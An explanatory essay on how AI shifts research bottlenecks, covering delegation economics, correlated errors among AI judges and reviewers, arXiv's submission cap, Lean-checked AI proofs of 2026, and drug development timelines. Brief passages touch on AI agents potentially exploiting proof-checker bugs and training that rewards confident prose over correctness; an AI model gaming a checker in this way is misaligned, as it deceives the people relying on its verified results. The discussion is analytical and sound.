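The harm from an undetected error comes later and often falls on someone other than the person who missed it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate and how carefully to check, and an employer who bears a different share of the losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory eventually loses 20 hours to each undetected error, but the researcher who let it through loses only three of those hours.

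| Choice | Expected cost to the researcher (hours) | Expected cost to the laboratory (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Delegate and check | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Delegate without checking | 1.9 | 11 |

Huang and colleagues find that delegating too much to AI can be entirely rational for a researcher, even when it is the worst choice for the laboratory. It doesn't require laziness or misplaced trust in AI. A slight difference in how well people spot errors can also tip them abruptly from doing every task of some kind by hand to delegating all of them.

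Delegation is more attractive when a failed attempt leaves usable partial results. With a two-hour check, delegation still breaks even when a failed attempt saves about a fifth of the work. But a failed attempt can waste time if, for instance, the researcher spends an hour trying to repair bad code before starting again.

The researcher can also ask for another attempt. If attempts fail independently and each takes 30 minutes to check, allowing a second attempt cuts the expected time from 2.9 hours to 2.2. If checking takes two hours, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%.

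### When AI checks AI

A second AI system could screen the results before the researcher sees them. Suppose it rejects 70% of the failures and, by mistake, 10% of the successes, and the researcher does all the rejected tasks by hand. With the two-hour check, the expected time falls from 4.4 hours to 3.7, so delegation now saves time. If the screen rejects only 20% of the failures, the expected time is 4.3 hours, and delegation still takes longer than doing the work by hand. The screen has to reject nearly half of the failures before delegation saves time.

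A checker may miss errors if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. If both systems have learned the same wrong meaning for a census variable, the checker will approve the faulty analysis. Looking for inconsistencies may not help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors that are internally consistent leave no contradiction to detect.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges err together when they choose the better of two responses. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the panel provides about as much information as

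n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second judge would catch only about two-fifths of the first one's errors.

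Using another company's model as the checker may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models from the same company shared more errors, but it found the same of more accurate models, so the problem could grow as models improve. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate on that test than a vote of all eleven.

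These judges compared chatbot responses, so the exact correlations may not carry over to research. Checking by a different method is more promising. Rerunning the code, repeating a measurement or putting a proof through a proof checker can expose a mistake that every language model would make.

### What AI reviewers find

One way to test an AI reviewer is to plant errors in real papers and count how many it reports. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) prefer this to the more common test of how closely an AI review resembles a human one. They planted 1,164 contradictions, and AI reviewers were more likely to find those closer to a paper's main claims.

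*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) and *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the system that reviewed submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems in two fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes that had led to corrections or retractions.

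| Study | Errors | Share found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted errors that undermine a key claim | 39%, with ten guesses |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted in AI papers | 60% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted in AI papers | 64% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science | 90% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted in astrophysics preprints | 71% |
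| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted in machine learning preprints | 81% |
| Litvak | 100 planted in psychology papers | 71% |

The errors differ too much in difficulty for the rows to show a trend. Results also depend heavily on the instructions. In the astrophysics test, Anthropic's agent Claude Code found 29% of the errors when the prompt only asked for a referee's report, and 61% when it gave detailed instructions. Even with detailed instructions, the agent never opened the papers that the preprints cited, although it could have.

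Litvak found that the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors and missed seven, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged its absence. This is a serious weakness because a missing control or an unreported failed test can ruin a study.

Someone also has to check the errors that AI systems flag. The best system in Litvak's test cost 30 cents a paper and made about 51 comments on each, about seven of which matched planted errors. At five minutes a comment, an author would need over four hours to go through them. Many of the other comments may have been right, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues did, and found that for most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in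 astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Running an AI reviewer many times finds more errors but also gives a person more items to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. Ten runs give a person about 100 items to sift for one critical error. Their tool is meant to avoid this by dividing the paper into sections, checking each in depth and merging the reports.

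AI reviewers already find real mistakes that people missed. People examined 316 problems that Bianchi and colleagues' checker had flagged in published papers and confirmed 83% of them. Across 2,500 papers, the checker found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. The average for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Authors who tried Google's tool before submitting to ICML, another leading AI conference, also found it useful. Of the 733 who answered a survey, 35% said it had found theoretical problems that took over an hour to fix. The respondents may have been the more enthusiastic users, and about a third of them did not rate the feedback as mostly factual.

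### More papers for the same reviewers

The break-even rule counts only the time of the person who delegates. In publishing, authors save time by using AI, while unpaid reviewers and moderators do much of the checking. If AI lets every author write twice as many papers, reviewers have twice as much to read, even if the papers are as good as before.

Submissions to three large AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) rose from about 24,000 in 2023 to an estimated 74,000 in 2026, according to Jayaram and colleagues. They don't attribute all of this growth to AI, and the field was expanding anyway. AAAI-26 received twice as many submissions as the previous year's conference and needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times as many as before.

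Reviewers are using AI too. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram Labs, a maker of AI-text detection software, that classified about 21% of ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and *Nature Communications* and found the reviews too positive and often generic. If AI writes both the paper and the review, an error that the two systems share may go unnoticed.

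arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, has resorted to rationing. Since 1 October 2026, it has allowed each submitter two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, Boboris explains, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators dealt with the few people who were well above it.

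arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", of authors who split one study into several papers, and of dense AI-written papers, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

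The limit did not stop the growth in submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 for October. But October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and a single month can't show whether the limit slowed growth. Most authors never submitted more than two papers a month, which restricts how much the limit can reduce submissions.

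The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace at which science enters the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, instead of how much science people are doing. This fairly describes a verification bottleneck, though removing the limit would not give the moderators more time. Another approach is to make authors do more of the checking. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly had not checked AI-generated text, but Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports doubts that anyone can enforce this at scale.

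### Whether AI can take over the checking

The obvious argument for automating review is its low price. The AAAI-26 system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Jayaram and colleagues argue that human reviewers can't keep up with AI-assisted science, so AI has to speed up checking too. AI has also improved quickly at finding errors. On their set of real errors, a single request to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55%, compared with 21% for the best system when the benchmark came out, although a more flexible grading method explains some of the gain.

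People who received both human and AI reviews at AAAI-26 rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Nearly half of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of a paper. The conference kept all its human reviewers, so the pilot did not test whether AI could replace any of them.

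A convincing test of whether AI can take over checking would use naturally occurring errors, including omissions, rather than planted ones. The errors would come from work written by AI as capable as the checker, and the test would count the human time spent on false alarms. A journal could randomly assign papers to AI review alone or to AI and human review, then pay independent teams to replicate a sample from each group. If the two groups had equally few remaining errors, AI could take over the checking for that kind of paper. A drop in reviewers' hours would be much weaker evidence, because reviewers could have stopped reading carefully.

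## Mathematics, where proofs can be checked by machine

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can take over much of this work from people. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. The one most mathematicians use is Lean, which has a library, Mathlib, of mathematics it has already checked. Recent AI has made it practical for mathematicians to check their own papers this way, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician*.

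### From a statement to an accepted proof

Checking a theorem in Lean involves a formal statement, a proof term and a small trusted program called the kernel. The formal statement is the theorem written in Lean's programming language. The proof term is an expression that assembles a proof from assumptions and earlier theorems. The kernel works out what the term proves and accepts it only if this matches the statement. Here is a complete example:

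```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which means that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The assumption is named h. The proof term after `:=` pairs the right half of h, which proves q, with the left half, which proves p. If the halves were in their original order, the term would prove "p and q" where the statement requires "q and p", and Lean would reject it.

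Real proofs are too long to write like this, so people and AI systems usually write higher-level commands, which Lean turns into a proof term. It doesn't matter how careless the author was, because a mistaken command won't produce a term that the kernel accepts.

The kernel can itself have bugs, and some past ones allowed proofs that 0 = 1, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers therefore recommend running a proof through several checkers, since different checkers are unlikely to share a bug. A public collection now contains 36 checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker bug without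 being told to.

### What a cheap and exact check is worth

If an AI system proves a hard theorem in only 1% of its attempts, about five of every 500 attempts will be correct. If Lean checked them all, it would accept only those five. A reviewer who recognises every good proof but also passes 5% of the bad ones would accept about 25 bad proofs as well, so only one in six accepted proofs would be correct. The check has to be more accurate when correct proofs are rarer.

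Lean can also check a proof piece by piece. In the earlier example of a ten-step project with an 80% success rate per step, catching each failure immediately cut the work from about 93 steps to 12.5. Seven experts on formal proof expect AI systems to work like this routinely, writing formal proofs as they go and using Lean to discard wrong reasoning (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*).

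An exact check also helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. If the judge favors confident prose, the model learns to write confident prose. A proof checker scores only correctness, and it can score millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. But it gives no credit for a nearly correct proof, so the model learns little from problems it never solves.

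Checking a formal proof by machine can take substantial computing power. Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code and asked the mathematician who writes the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, to look at it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician's own computer quickly ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is still trivial next to the effort of having experts read the proof. When checking takes so little effort, delegation can be worthwhile under the break-even rule for checking even if AI nearly always fails.

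### The results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly 9% led to a solution or progress. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, the total comes to about 32 hours per result, which is little for problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

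About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three that had none. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 20 November, Aaronson knew of several AI results without Lean certificates that had been retracted, but none with certificates. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust a certificate than this record, which is fairly weak evidence because the three October withdrawals came from a single mistake and hardly anyone had read the other papers closely.

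Early in November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture is about polynomials that take yes-or-no variables and have values between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial varies appreciably, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, and the size of that influence depends on the polynomial's degree but not on the number of variables.

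Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* why this limits quantum computers. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind in the bits of its data, with degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the data. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial barely varies, and can then predict the quantum algorithm's answer. So on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

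The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. In 2019, Aaronson blogged about an earlier human attempt at a proof, which turned out to be wrong.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis limits the difference between the number of primes up to n and a standard estimate to roughly the square root of n. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Reading it at one line a second would take about 590 eight-hour days, but checking it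 by machine took one day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account of guiding the search. Alpöge started with a simpler version of the problem, then moved to a setting that might combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that proved crucial. The October release seems to have needed much less guidance.

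Benchmark scores have risen just as fast. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of hard problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Tier 4, its hardest level, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The newly proved theorems are better evidence about research, because somebody already knew the answers to the benchmark problems and a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning.

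### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that the nth powers of two positive integers never add up to another nth power if n is at least 3. A version covering all natural numbers looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

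That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ but adds the condition that a is greater than c, the theorem becomes trivial, because aⁿ is already greater than cⁿ. Lean will then accept a short proof of a statement still labeled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

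A paper's Lean code does not always cover its main theorem. OpenAI's release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

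A newer case is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which implies that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. OpenAI disproved it in December with six papers and a Lean proof. The Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the papers state that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

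On the day of the Riemann announcement, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would still have to check which theorem Alpöge had proved in Lean. This turned out to be easy, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

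Other theorems lack such a ready-made statement. The Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines of code just to state, because Mathlib doesn't yet have the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

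Xena regards the proof's existence as by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a definition on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. However, this argument works only for mistakes that make a theorem false. If the definition of "finite simple group" were accidentally too narrow, the theorem would be easier to prove and Lean would still accept the proof. Someone therefore has to read the definitions, though reading 5,600 lines is far less work than reading the proof.

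### The same method in software

Programmers can use a proof assistant to prove that a program has some property, such as never crashing. This used to be slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found.

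The seL4 proof showed that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires. Many useful security properties are much narrower, so these numbers don't mean that Claude did the equivalent of 123 seL4 projects. For example, one of Anthropic's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program could satisfy this and still give wrong answers, fail on larger inputs or misbehave when it runs several threads at once.

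Breitner's con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. But a checker that rejected everything would also have this property. Users know that con-leche is useful because they have run it on real proofs.

Deciding what to prove is harder when verifying software than when working on a famous conjecture. Mathematicians already agree on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but each new program needs its own specification, and its users may want things nobody thought to write down. Most science has the same problem. No formal statement captures "this drug is worth taking", so a proof checker can settle only parts of the question.

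### Questions and libraries

The best-known results of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for example, had been open for 17 years, and some graduate students had built their whole research programmes around it. AI can solve well-known problems much faster than mathematicians accumulated them, and choosing new ones could then become a bottleneck.

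Famous problems also attract duplicated work. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. OpenAI released its own proof later that day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's lower bound is stronger. The second proof may contain different ideas, but the two companies settled one conjecture, so adding up their efforts would overstate the number of effective researchers.

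Choosing definitions is a human task for now because a poor choice can make later work harder without making any theorem false. Avigad and colleagues describe how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a proof about packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team of people already working on the formalisation tried to clean up the AI's code, but eventually found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

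Avigad and colleagues also expect little lasting value from the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in 11 days. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the benefit of formalising it had to come from definitions and intermediate results that others could reuse. They argue that a bad formalisation of known mathematics is worse than none, partly because it can discourage people from doing the job properly. That seems too pessimistic if AI can soon rewrite a bad library as easily as it wrote one, but someone would still have to decide what makes a library good.

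### Understanding, and whether the bottleneck has moved

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that no human yet appeared to understand it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra what one central component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

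The Riemann proof is even less accessible. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years.

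On this view, the bottleneck has moved to understanding proofs because they are now easy to check. Avigad and colleagues hold that knowledge isn't worth having until it contributes to understanding, and they complain that most of OpenAI's write-ups are impenetrable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI seems to accept part of the criticism, since it has promised better exposition and will fund workshops on understanding major AI results. As at arXiv before it limited submissions, papers are arriving faster than people can deal with them.

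By Amdahl's law, the time mathematicians spend understanding each other's results could limit the gains from automating proofs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding and checking proofs takes 80% of mathematicians' time and understanding other people's results takes 20%. If AI did the first part instantly and the second got no faster, mathematicians could produce theorems that people understand at most five times as fast.

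The opposite view is that a correct theorem is useful before anyone understands its proof. Number theorists have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and these no longer depend on an assumption. AI can also prove further results before people understand the earlier ones. In October, OpenAI proved that computers can multiply large n-by-n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps. Seven weeks later, it proved that no method can do fundamentally better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected this second result to be nearly as hard as P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

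AI can also help people understand proofs faster. Blanc, Docter and two other researchers at MIT and Stanford studied the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and wrote a readable account organised around four main steps, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). They mention using Anthropic's public models in the process. Their account is dated 7 November, within days of the announcement, and Aaronson had known of the proof for only several weeks by then, so the work probably took weeks rather than years.

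Other proofs may not go this smoothly. This one attracted four specialists immediately, and it evidently contained ideas that people could extract. If each of the 372 October results needed a similar team, there would be nearly 1,500 places to fill, and many of the same few experts would be needed on several teams. The Riemann proof may need far more work than that.

Which view is right depends largely on what counts as mathematical output. Checking is no longer much of a bottleneck in settling questions that people have already stated precisely, but human comprehension now limits progress in giving people new ideas. Nobody knows how tightly, because AI is improving at explanation as well as proof. A better measure than the number of theorems would be how often other mathematicians use the ideas. Avigad and colleagues name two AI results whose ideas other mathematicians have already used,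 OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's on the density of zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

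## Laboratory and clinical research, where answers arrive slowly

A computer can check a mathematical proof in a day, but testing whether a drug slows a disease that takes years to progress takes far longer. Laboratory and clinical research is limited by three things that people often confuse: hands-on work, calendar time and poor prediction. Hands-on work includes pipetting, feeding cells and examining patients. Calendar time is the wait while cells grow or doctors follow patients for a year. Poor prediction means that results in cells, animals or short trials do not reliably predict what will work in people.

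Only hands-on work counts towards the automation share, because waiting is not a human task. A laboratory could therefore reach a share of 100% and still have to wait for its cells. Suppose an experiment takes eight hours of work and then 20 hours in an incubator. If machines do the work instantly, each round takes 20 hours instead of 28, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Running many experiments side by side produces more answers per round, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

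Poor prediction wastes whole projects. A team may spend years on a compound that was never going to work, and the trial would still have failed even if machines had done all the hands-on work for free.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes much of life science as limited by how quickly researchers can run an experiment, learn from it and design the next one. To speed up this cycle, OpenAI connected GPT-5, its leading model in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

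In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an effort to make a protein more cheaply and explain who did what. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-up cells (the lysate), a DNA template and a mixture of salts, sugars and other reagents. The test protein glows, so its yield is easy to measure.

| Task | Who or what did it |
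|---|---|
| Choosing the reagents and their amounts for each mixture | GPT-5 |
| Interpreting the results and suggesting new reagents | GPT-5 |
| Dispensing, incubating and measuring | Robots |
| Writing the robots' protocols | People |
| Preparing materials, loading and unloading the machines | People |
| Buying the extra reagents that GPT-5 suggested | People |
| Retesting the best mixtures in larger tubes | People |

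In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, and its yield was 27% higher. A program screened GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them, and only two of 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of those, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

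It is hard to tell how much of the 40% is due to GPT-5, because there was no comparison group with the same robots and materials. The results improved sharply in the third round after the initial one, but by then the staff had also improved the lysate and the DNA template. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper containing the recipe it was trying to beat.

Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the published recipe's cost. The robots added a fixed amount of each to every screening reaction, so GPT-5 seems not to have chosen these amounts, which were smaller than in the published recipe. At the old yield, the smaller amounts alone would have cut the cost from $698 to about $560 a gram, which is half of the total saving. GPT-5 still deserves some credit for this half, because its mixtures produced more protein than before despite containing less lysate and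 DNA.

Most of the project's six months presumably went on preparing materials, working through dozens of plates per round and fixing problems such as reagents that came out of solution. Each reaction usually spent 20 hours in the incubator, which a stronger model wouldn't shorten, but six months is long enough for about 200 incubations in a row, and the project had only six rounds. More automation could speed up much of the preparation, plate work and troubleshooting. It would do less to cut costs, because reagents and consumables already cost more than staff in such laboratories, according to Smith and colleagues.

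Even in this tidy system, yields in the small wells that the robots used for screening did not reliably predict yields in tubes. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, while another mixture had the same yield in tubes and 0.72 in the wells. A team that relied on the wells alone could easily have discarded its best recipe. Smith and colleagues also tried one of their top mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it produced only six in large enough amounts to see clearly on a gel.

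### From a drug target to an approved drug

Drug development takes much longer. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) gives an average of 10–15 years from discovering a target (usually a protein that a drug could act on) to approval in the United States.

The review *AI in Drug Discovery* puts the usual time from target to first human trial at three to six years, so 4.5 years is a reasonable middle value. Animal safety tests and other preparation probably take about one of those years, judging by rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease that Insilico Medicine developed with AI. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a compound worth developing. The company's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives 30 months from the start of the project to clinical testing, which leaves about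 12 months for the preparation.

Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that analyses health data and runs trials. The regulator's review can be a small part of this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a priority review of one psoriasis drug in September 2026 and should decide by mid-March 2027, pharmaphorum reports in *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

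| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Discovery, from target to compound | 3.5 |
| Preclinical safety tests and preparation | 1 |
| Trials, including the gaps between them | 9.5 |
| Regulatory review | 0.5 |
| Total | 14.5 |

If discovery were instantaneous, a successful drug would take 11 years instead of 14.5, which is only 1.3 times as fast. Insilico's 18-month discovery time would save two of the 3.5 years spent on discovery.

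Most drugs fail, and the time spent on failures counts too. Phase I trials check a drug's safety in a small group of people, phase II trials are the first real test of whether it works in patients, and phase III trials try to confirm that it does in a larger group. According to ProMarket, about half of drugs normally get through phase I, and around 40% of those get through phase II. Suppose that 60% of the remaining drugs get through phase III and win approval, and that the three phases take 2, 3 and 4.5 years. Then only 12% of the compounds that enter trials would reach patients, or about seven failures for each approval.

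The next table adds up the years spent on all of these programmes, successful or not, for each approved drug.

| Change | Years for a successful drug | Programme-years per approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 75 |
| Discovery takes no time | 11 | 46 |
| Half as many failures in every phase | 14.5 | 27 |

Halving the failures raises the success rates to 75%, 70% and 80%, so 42% of compounds reach patients instead of 12%. A successful drug takes as long to develop as before, but companies abandon far fewer others. Instant discovery saves 3.5 years on every attempt, including the ones that fail, so it looks better in the right-hand column than in the middle one. It still saves much less than halving the failures.

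The table gives a year of discovery the same weight as a year of a large trial, but discovery accounts for less of the cost. Trials and the failures within them make up most of the roughly $2.6 billion that, according to ProMarket, it costs to bring a drug to market. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that raising phase II success from the median to the level of the top quarter of companies would save $383 million per approved drug.

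Cancer drugs have even worse odds. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, they take 10.8 years on average to go through the three phases, and fewer than 5% pass all of them. At that rate, around 20 or more fail for each one approved, which makes better prediction correspondingly more valuable.

So far, trials have not become quicker overall. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the length of clinical development was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, equal to the 2022 peak. IQVIA attributes this to slow enrolment, longer trials and the gaps between them. People could shorten some of this time. AI might find eligible patients sooner or help plan the next trial before the current one ends, although rules reserve parts of the work for doctors. But a trial that has to measure how much lung function patients lose in a year takes at least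 a year.

Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring something earlier, such as lung function after 12 weeks, but they then have to predict the one-year result from the 12-week one.

### AlphaFold and the rest of the chain

AlphaFold 3, a version of the protein-structure system that Jones uses as an example, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which is closer to what a drug designer needs.

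The drug rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that once the structure of one region of TNIK was known, an AI system generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds there and fill a deep pocket nearby. The structure, which did not necessarily come from AlphaFold, helped the designers find a molecule that would stick to TNIK, but they couldn't learn from it whether blocking TNIK would help someone with scarred lungs.

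If structure prediction saved a whole year of discovery on every drug, which is probably generous, a successful drug in the timeline above would take 13.5 years instead of 14.5, and programme-years per approval would fall from 75 to 66. For a target whose structure was already known, the saving is close to zero. But for a structural biologist whose project consists mainly of working out a structure, the same tool may remove most of the work. And for some targets, nobody would have attempted a drug without a structure, so the benefit is an extra drug rather than a saved year.

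The version of AlphaFold that made accurate predictions of protein structures widely available came out in 2021. A drug project that began that year with one of those structures would finish around 2035 if it took 14.5 years to get from target to approval.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

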